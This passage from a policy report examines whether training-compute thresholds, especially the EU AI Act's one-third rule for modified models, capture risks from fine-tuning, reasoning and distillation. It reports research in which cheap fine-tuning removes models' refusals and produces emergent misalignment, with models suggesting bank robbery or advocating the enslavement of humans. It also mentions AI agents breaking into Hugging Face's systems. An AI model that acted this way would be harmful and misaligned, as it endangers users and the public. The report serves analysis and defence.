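Ordinary data also weakened the safeguards, which matters more for regulation. After a single pass through Alpaca, a popular dataset for teaching models to follow everyday instructions, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. A second harmless dataset, Dolly, produced smaller increases in both. When the researchers mixed 500 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose only to 19.7%, still more than three times the starting rate. A company that fine-tunes a model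 to tutor schoolchildren, an example Qi and colleagues use, could therefore make it less safe without meaning to or knowing it.

The weakness has persisted in newer models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences, and weakened the safeguards of every one while largely preserving its general ability. In OpenAI's own tests of gpt-oss, fine-tuning reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero.

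The amount of compute used is almost no guide to this effect. The formula gives nearly the same figure for a job that removes a model's safeguards as for a harmless job of the same length, and the smallest experiments used far less than the 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP of the ordinary job. Casper and colleagues estimate that undoing even a strong defence may take only minutes and tens of dollars. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can at least examine the data and test the finished model, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither when others fine-tune it.

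### Attempts to make open-weight models resistant

The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall or repair the copies, so researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive modification. They often measure resistance in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the model's parameters once after a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues observe that inventors of safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while tests by other researchers found that state-of-the-art safeguards withstand several hundred steps. Safeguards that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

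An alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For some, they first removed documents likely to contain knowledge related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the main training documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

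The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models withstood this more than ten times as long as the best defences added after training. By the formula, this fine-tuning took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.06% of the compute used for the original training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly defeated the main defence that the researchers added after training for comparison.

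Filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it with the question, and no defence the researchers tried withstood a combination of attacks. Their tests used multiple-choice questions and similar exercises, which measure factual knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced.

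The two results are compatible because halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing nearly all of it. Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, conclude that filtering can work for a whole field of science but not for simple tendencies, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Filtering can therefore limit the skills that fine-tuning brings out, but it does little to stop fine-tuning from removing a model's refusals.

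*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading developers already do some basic filtering of training data, and cites evidence that removing whole documents discards good text along with the bad. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies did not publish precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result, so a regulator reading their public documents would have difficulty telling thorough filtering from superficial filtering.

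Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering in *DETER*, training models during pre-training to be worse at a subject. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Bringing a model of 1 billion parameters up to the medical performance of an unfiltered one took more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as after filtering alone. This is a large gain in resistance, but on a very small model, and the modifier would still need little compute. Even 20 times the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used would be only about 1% of the tokens in their model's original training.

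Biological models raise the same problem. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing data can improve some of its dangerous capabilities. The study tests filtering on protein models of different sizes by measuring how much compute it takes to recover what the filter removed. This is a good use of compute figures because they show how hard a safeguard is to undo. The developer could take the measurement before release, without needing a report from anyone who modifies the model.

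### Unintended changes in general behaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that advocated enslaving humans. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in other areas.

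In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, slightly more so with the subtle ones, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

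Emergent misalignment was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. This is good evidence that it is distinct from a loss of safeguards, although one fine-tuning job can cause both.

Later work confirmed the effect outside OpenAI. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, each on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% after fine-tuning on good advice in the same subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found rates of 27% to 35% on questions outside the training subject, for models fine-tuned on medical, finance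 and sports data.

Applying the formula to the largest of Vetter and colleagues' models allows a comparison with the experiment on filtered models. The table lists three jobs in order of compute.

| Fine-tuning job | Approximate compute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, 5,400 examples of harmful advice (Vetter and colleagues) | At most 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP | 25% to 35% of answers misaligned |
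| 6.9 billion parameters, 305 million tokens of biology text (O'Brien and colleagues) | 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP | Filtered model strongly resisted regaining the knowledge |
| 70 billion parameters, 100 million tokens of company documents | 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP | Usually a better product, possibly with weaker safeguards |

The modification that used the least compute caused the most obvious misbehaviour, but a regulator that ranked these modifications by compute would look at it last. The compute figure for that modification is an upper limit, calculated as if every example were as long as the experiment allowed.

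The best-supported explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens characters the model already learned from its pre-training text. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns, or features, that people can often interpret. One feature corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. In one of Vetter and colleagues' models, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time without any harmful fine-tuning.

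OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that harmful fine-tuning also weakens other features, and that restoring them can make the model behave well again. Vetter and colleagues likewise found that features linked to refusals and to the model's identity as an assistant became weaker. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model misbehaves more on some questions than others, and that the original model's internal activity partly predicts which ones. If that holds up, an upstream developer might be able to warn modifiers about its model's weak points.

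Two findings make the effect less alarming. First, OpenAI's researchers needed only 200 harmless examples to completely suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Second, the datasets known to cause the effect were written by models. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause it, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model generated from the same pages did. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also saw only weak effects from human data. A hospital supplier that trains on doctors' notes is therefore probably at less risk than one that has a model write its training examples. But a supplier can reverse the misalignment only if it notices it, and one that tests only medical accuracy may miss it.

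### How often fine-tuning causes harm

Most fine-tuning is benign. Williams and colleagues point out that downstream modifiers adapt models to fields that upstream developers lack the time or knowledge to serve, and that some of them find and fix safety problems. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than 900,000, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations on Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. A duty on every modifier would fall mostly on people doing useful and harmless work.

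Williams and colleagues also found verifiable cases of concrete harm "surprisingly scarce", partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. Casper and colleagues, however, report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The two accounts are largely compatible, because the evidence of harm is strong for abusive images but thin for the large-scale attacks that compute thresholds are meant to prevent.

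Testing is a better way to find all three effects than measuring compute. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the original model, so that investigators can put the same questions to both versions and see whether a fault came from the upstream developer or the modifier. This comparison would have exposed every change in the experiments above, provided the questions went beyond the modifier's own field. But nobody can test a modified model without knowing it exists, and platforms such as Hugging Face already struggle to identify models that break their rules. Before release, upstream developers could test how their models behave after harmful modification. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so.

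## Capability gained outside the large training run, 2024 to 2026

The largest developers also improve their models after pre-training with relatively little compute, and they have relied on this much more since 2024. Before then, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and several competitors released reasoning models within months.

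Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that nearly every major regulation of frontier AI, in force or in draft, assumes that new capability comes mainly from larger pre-training runs. The examples include the EU threshold, Executive Order 14110 and American export controls on chips. While the assumption held, regulators could roughly predict a model's ability from the size of its training run, and they had only a few large companies to watch.

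Caputo thought the assumption might fail because developers were running out of text. One estimate put the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens, and leading models already used about 15 trillion. Developers usually enlarge the model and the data together, so 100 times the compute takes about ten times the text. One more 100-fold increase in compute would use half the stock, and a second would need five times as much text as exists. Caputo's paper, a draft from early 2025, relied partly on press reports. Caputo accepted that existing rules would keep working if AI progress stalled or if pre-training began to grow quickly again. Progress continued as developers improved their models through reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and distillation. The compute for each of these counts differently toward the EU threshold.

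### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters so that the model produces more like the successful ones. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. Epoch AI had limited data for this estimate, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

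Suppose an older model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training and 5 × 10^23 afterwards. With the new methods, a developer could match it using 5 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training and the same 5 × 10^23 afterwards. The total would fall from 5.05 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or from about five times the EU threshold to just over half of it.

This happens even though the EU counts reinforcement learning. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should count all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates and, as a general rule, any compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Caputo had thought the Act's wording might have to be stretched a long way to cover reasoning models, and the guidelines largely settled that doubt. But a FLOP of reinforcement learning has recently added far more capability than a FLOP of pre-training, and both count equally toward the total.

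The guidelines exclude compute used for exploratory experiments and other work that improves a model only through what people learn from it. These experiments take up most of AI companies' spending on compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The exclusion is reasonable because an experiment's compute would be hard to divide among all the models that benefit from it. However, a company's research can then grow while the compute it reports for each model shrinks. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5, its main model of 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

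Each earlier generation of GPT took about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was in a hurry and lacked enough experimental compute or suitable data to apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale, so it applied them to a smaller model.

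Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, though it labels the figure speculative. If that is right, the model was well above the EU threshold but below the 10^26 threshold in the revoked American order. Most state-of-the-art models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 also fell below 10^26, because they took less than three times GPT-4's compute, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

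Epoch AI expects training compute to start growing again. By one estimate, developers can increase reinforcement-learning compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute after eight months, and further growth would raise the total considerably. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Renewed growth would put the largest new models further above the thresholds, but smaller models that already benefit from the new methods would stay below them.

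### Longer reasoning at the time of use

A model can also use more compute on each question, either by reasoning at length before answering or by producing many separate answers from which a program picks the best or the most common. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes a pattern that other researchers had observed, in which accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy by about the same amount.

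Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing inference compute with pre-training compute, with every increase measured in factors of ten:

Effective increase = increase in pre-training + 0.7 × increase in inference

The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP took about 16 times as much, or 1.2 factors of ten. Dividing 1.2 by 0.7 gives 1.7 factors of ten, so the smaller model would need about 52 times its usual inference compute to perform as well. The studies behind the 0.7 suggest values from 0.5 to 1. At 0.5 the smaller model would need about 250 times its usual inference compute, and at 1 it would need 16 times.

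None of this is expensive for a single question. At two operations per parameter per token, the model uses about 7 × 10^15 FLOP to answer if it writes 52,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000. That would cost half a cent at Heim and Koessler's price for training, but the real cost would be higher because chips usually run less efficiently when answering questions than in training.

The rule of thumb has limits. Ord notes that many techniques stop improving beyond a certain amount of inference compute, and that the gains are largest on problems with checkable answers or problems that take people a long time. However, the point at which gains stop was rising. On one benchmark, OpenAI's o3 was still improving at 10,000 times the compute of o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

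The EU threshold counts inference compute only if the answers become training data. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's emerging approach to frontier AI, and found that none attaches duties to inference. The comparison is limited because Trump had already revoked the order, the British code is not binding, and American state laws are left out. Ansari considers thresholds useful for a first check on models but not sufficient, and also assesses ways to monitor inference directly.

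Adding inference compute to a threshold would be difficult. Ord argues that thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, while inference compute depends on how someone uses the model. The 70-billion-parameter model could be below a combined threshold for a customer who asks quick questions and above it for one who pays for long reasoning. The second customer has not fine-tuned the model, so it is not a downstream modifier. Unless it works in a regulated field, there may be no application-level rule for it either.

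The cost of long reasoning offers some protection, because somebody has to pay for it on every question, while a developer pays for training only once. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. These limits constrain a company with millions of customers more than an attacker with a few hard questions. Ord expected heavy inference to make open-weight models less attractive and less dangerous, since users would have to pay for the compute themselves. So far, prices seem to have made these models more attractive. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of the software company Kong reports a surge in their use because the leading models are "too expensive".

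### Small models trained on larger ones

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made a reasoning model called R1 and distilled it into several smaller models by training them on its answers. On a set of mathematics problems, R1 solved 97.3%, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 94.3%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 83.9%. The gaps were larger on a test of advanced science questions, where R1 scored 71.5% and the same two smaller models scored 62.1% and 33.8%.

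Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens. By the formula for training compute, the 32-billion-parameter student would need about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP for this, compared with 4 × 10^24 for training R1. This comparison exaggerates the saving because it leaves out the student's own pre-training. Epoch AI thinks distillation reduces the compute a developer needs several times over across a broad range of tasks, but probably less than tenfold. It calls the evidence patchy and notes that small distilled models often do worse at recalling facts.

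In the EU, a provider that trains a student model on a teacher model's non-public answers must count the compute used to generate them. This includes answers it discarded, so a provider that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

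The guidelines are less clear about whether to count the compute that trained the teacher model. They count the compute behind existing parameters when a new model starts from those parameters or merges them. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm note, interprets them as also counting the original model's compute for distilled versions. But the note applies this to whether the smaller model is general-purpose, which has a much lower threshold than systemic risk. Epoch AI leaves open whether a larger model's compute should count toward a smaller one trained on its outputs.

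Even a clear rule would be hard to apply when the teacher model belongs to a competitor. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as distilling R1 takes. None of the three could have reported how much compute Anthropic used to train Claude, because Anthropic does not have to tell them.

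Developers can also combine distillation with longer reasoning. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go. The program chose better moves when it searched through continuations than when it chose without searching, so DeepMind trained it to predict the moves that the search selected. The improved program then searched better, and DeepMind repeated the cycle. After 40 days and 4.9 million games, it played at about the level of a human professional without any search, and far above the best humans with search.

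Ord thinks the same cycle might work for language models but is not sure. The EU would count the compute, since it goes into private training data and parameter updates. But Ord reads the Act as requiring oversight only once the model is deployed in the EU, so a company could repeat the cycle many times before outsiders knew how capable its model had become. Ansari cites a different reading, under which the Act covers AI systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions.

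A developer could use the methods in this section deliberately to stay under a threshold, but these methods save so much money that developers have reason to use them anyway.

### Whether the strongest models still use the most compute

Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Eight points on that scale is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months later.

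| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
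| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

All three open-weight models are below the EU threshold. Each used less than a third of GPT-4's compute and scored at least 14 points higher. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. Their margins of error overlap, so the index can't show which is better. xAI's Grok 4 scored lower than GPT-5, though it may have used nearly eight times as much compute.

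Defenders of thresholds can reply that companies with the most compute still lead. Epoch AI concluded that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not close the whole gap through better ideas, copying or distillation. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combined. But this comparison covers all of a company's compute, including experiments and serving customers, whereas a threshold measures the training of one model. Epoch AI acknowledges that the models with the most training compute are not always the best.

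The reply therefore works better for some thresholds than for others. Every closed model in the table exceeds 10^25, so the EU's threshold covers the leading models, but only Grok 4 exceeds 10^26. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the pattern has continued, because Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or most other 2026 models.

### How long the lead lasts

The EU threshold is least useful for models that trail the leading ones by a few months. According to Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025. The gap has averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. Within a year, models that fit on consumer hardware catch up to what the leading models could do earlier. People can then run them without any cloud company being able to see how they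 are used.

Lags in cyber capability are longer. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), the strongest open-weight model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, a four-month lag could be seven or eight months, though part of the difference may come from outside companies running open-weight models badly.

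In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios points out that ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. General benchmarks do not measure cyber capability, so this does not refute Amodei. The Interconnects newsletter article *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* calls K3 the strongest open model so far and argues that distillation from American models explains at most a small part of its ability. If so, restricting access to the leading American models' outputs would do little to preserve the American lead.

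The provider of an open-weight model below the EU threshold can also have fewer duties than the provider of a closed model of the same size. The Act exempts providers from some ordinary duties for general-purpose models if they publish the parameters, the architecture and information on use, and do not charge for access. The Commission counts a fee for commercial use as charging, even if academic use is free. The exemption doesn't extend to systemic-risk models, so an open-weight provider whose model crosses the threshold can lose the exemption as well as take on the systemic-risk duties. In the United States, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

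The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a model four months behind may not meet the standard. There is a good argument for a relative standard, at least in cybersecurity. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Testing the leading models would also help regulators predict what open-weight models are likely to do a few months later.

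The argument is weaker when defenders are slow. A model that can attack a hospital's computers can still do so after a better model appears, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. The Next Web reports a dispute over whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and its head says that tools that stop one attack can stop millions. A critic replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

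In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned Mozilla's security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Against attacks like these, defenders have only the time between a fix's publication and its installation, however many months the open-weight model is behind the leading models.

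## The EU's one-third rule for modified models, 2025

Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so a model below the EU threshold may change after release. The AI Act's preamble acknowledges that modifying or fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new one, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* set a rule for this on 18 July 2025. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces model providers' duties, and it uses the guidelines to do so.

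The European Commission had published a draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), in April and took comments for a month. The draft and the final text lead to different results in one of the cases below.

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm note, dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but describes what the European Commission published in 2025. On 1 May 2026 the Commission's page still gave 18 July 2025 as the publication date and listed no revision, so the note's July date probably has the wrong year. The April date may refer to a list of questions and answers about the same rules from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes that list. The Commission could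 have revised the guidelines after May 2026, but the note is weak evidence that it did.

### Which models count as general-purpose

The Act defines a GPAI model by its generality and the range of tasks it performs competently, which a small company would struggle to measure. The Commission therefore adopted an indicative criterion that a model meets if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Compute has the advantage of combining the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure. The Act's preamble refers to models with at least a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data, and the Commission regards 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model of that size.

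Parameter count tracks the compute criterion only loosely. The guidelines give calculated training compute for eight models with roughly a billion parameters, ranging from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. One model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the criterion because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens, while another with 600 million parameters exceeds it because it was trained on 36 trillion.

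A model's actual capabilities can also override the compute criterion. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model still counts as general-purpose if it took less than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission raised the threshold from the draft's 10^22 FLOP after concluding that several of the small models used to set that figure, which academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained for research, were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

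The draft also suggested that a model able only to write code might be too narrow to count as general-purpose. Hacker and Holweg objected that code is used in finance, health care, defence and most other fields, so a coding model performs many different tasks. The final text drops the example and treats code as a kind of text. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI identified at least 201 models above the criterion and another 126 that might be.

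### One model from pre-training onwards

The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. Any later changes the provider makes, or pays someone else to make on its behalf, are part of the same model, even after release. Under the draft, a provider that modified its own model with more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP would have created a distinct model with its own documentation. The final rule suits companies that keep improving a released model through reinforcement learning, because they can update one set of documents. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks continuously throughout the lifecycle.

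A provider whose model is below 10^25 FLOP must also keep counting compute throughout the model's lifecycle. If it trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it, and later adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of further training, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the provider must notify the Commission and the presumption of systemic risk applies.

The lifecycle rule also affects deadlines. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, and the Commission applies that date to the model's entire lifecycle. A company that keeps improving a model from early 2025 without a new pre-training run therefore seems to keep the later deadline. This is a considerable concession, because developers now add so much capability after pre-training.

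Different rules apply when someone other than the provider modifies a model, but it is not always clear who made the modification. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's own service, the customer supplies the data but the developer holds the parameters. The Commission will decide these cases individually and says that control over the parameters may be an important factor. If it attributes the change to the developer, the developer's existing duties cover the modified model. Modifiers of open-weight models hold the parameters themselves, so the rule for downstream modifiers matters most for them.

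### When a modifier becomes a provider

A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The idea comes from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, which allows a product to count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. For models, the Commission again offers compute as an indicative criterion:

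Compute used for the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

In ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters, a modifier effectively meets the criterion by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer used.

The Commission chose a relative criterion so as not to discourage people from modifying small models. A given dataset takes ten times as much compute on a model ten times the size, so a fixed threshold would treat people who trained on the same data differently depending on the size of the model they modified. But the relative criterion treats models differently according to how much text their developers used. Two of the Commission's examples are the model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and another with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion. Training the larger model on 2 trillion new tokens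 uses well over a third of the original amount of data, while training the smaller one on the same tokens uses about an eighteenth.

For an ordinary GPAI model, the Commission counts as training compute only the compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. For a systemic-risk model, or to determine whether a model is one, it uses a wider total that includes the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data. In both cases, the annex allows a company that distils a larger model to leave out the compute used to train that larger model. Hacker and Holweg would instead presume that a model distilled from one above a threshold has inherited its abilities, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

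Many modifiers will not know how much compute the original took. If the original provider has not told them and they cannot estimate it, fixed values replace the third:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, which is a third of 10^25;
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other GPAI model, which is a third of 10^23.

Each fixed value is a third of the lowest compute at which a model normally enters that class, so a modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute usually faces a lower threshold than one who does. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third of the training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is equivalent to training on 5 trillion tokens and would cost about 1.5 million dollars at Heim and Koessler's price. The fixed value is equivalent to about 79 billion tokens, which would cost about 23,000 dollars. Upstream developers can therefore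 spare their users legal duties by publishing their training compute.

### Three modifications under the draft and the final text

The ordinary fine-tuning job on 100 million tokens of company documents, at 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, falls far below the threshold in every version of the rule. It uses about 1/800 of the fixed value of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 1/70 of the draft's threshold for modifiers, which was 3 × 10^21 FLOP regardless of the original model's size.

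The draft would have covered somewhat larger jobs, though. The medical-software company that made three passes through a billion tokens of clinical notes used 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Eight passes would have used about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP, cost about $2,400 in compute, and made the company a model provider. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) told European companies that April that no publicly available model met the draft's thresholds for modification. That was probably too optimistic about the lower threshold, which a company could reach by training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 7 billion tokens.

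Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and another company modifies it with 2 × 10^24. The modification uses 40% as much compute as the original training, which is more than a third, so the modifier becomes the provider of a GPAI model. The total of 7 × 10^24 stays below the threshold for systemic risk. The result is the same under the draft. Whether the modifier reaches this result depends on its estimate of the original compute, and the Commission accepts errors of up to 30%. A modifier that estimated 6.5 × 10^24 would be within that margin, and because a third of its estimate is 2.2 × 10^24, it would conclude in good faith that it had no duties.

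In the third case, a company uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify another company's model, which was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the modification is only 22% of the original compute. The Commission's draft would have added the two amounts together, making the modifier the provider of a systemic-risk model if it knew or should have known the original compute. The final section on modifiers omits this rule and keeps only the one-third criterion, which the company does not meet.

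| Original and modification (FLOP) | Share of original | April draft | Final text, original compute known | Final text, original compute unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10^24 and 4.2 × 10^19 | 0.0007% | No provider duties | No provider duties | No provider duties |
| 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 | 40% | Ordinary provider duties | Ordinary provider duties | Ordinary provider duties |
| 9 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 | 22% | Systemic-risk duties, if the modifier knew or should have known the total | No provider duties | Ordinary provider duties |

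The modified model in the last row exceeds the Act's training-compute threshold, but probably no provider has systemic-risk duties for it. The original developer is responsible only for the model it released, and the modifier does not qualify as a provider. If the original developer had done the same training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. The draft had included the addition rule because the original provider would not have assessed the systemic risks of a model below the threshold, so without the rule nobody would have assessed those of the modified model.

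The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that the change was significant. It can also designate a model below the systemic-risk compute threshold as a systemic-risk model, but that helps little unless someone counts as the modified model's provider.

This gap is narrow at present. A modification that uses no more than a third of the original model's compute can bring the total past 10^25 FLOP only if the original took at least 7.5 × 10^24, since a third of that is 2.5 × 10^24. Epoch AI estimates that three leading open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026 took between 4.2 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24. Raising the largest of them, Kimi K2.5, above the threshold would take at least 4.2 × 10^24 more, or 72% of its original compute, so the modifier would become a provider.

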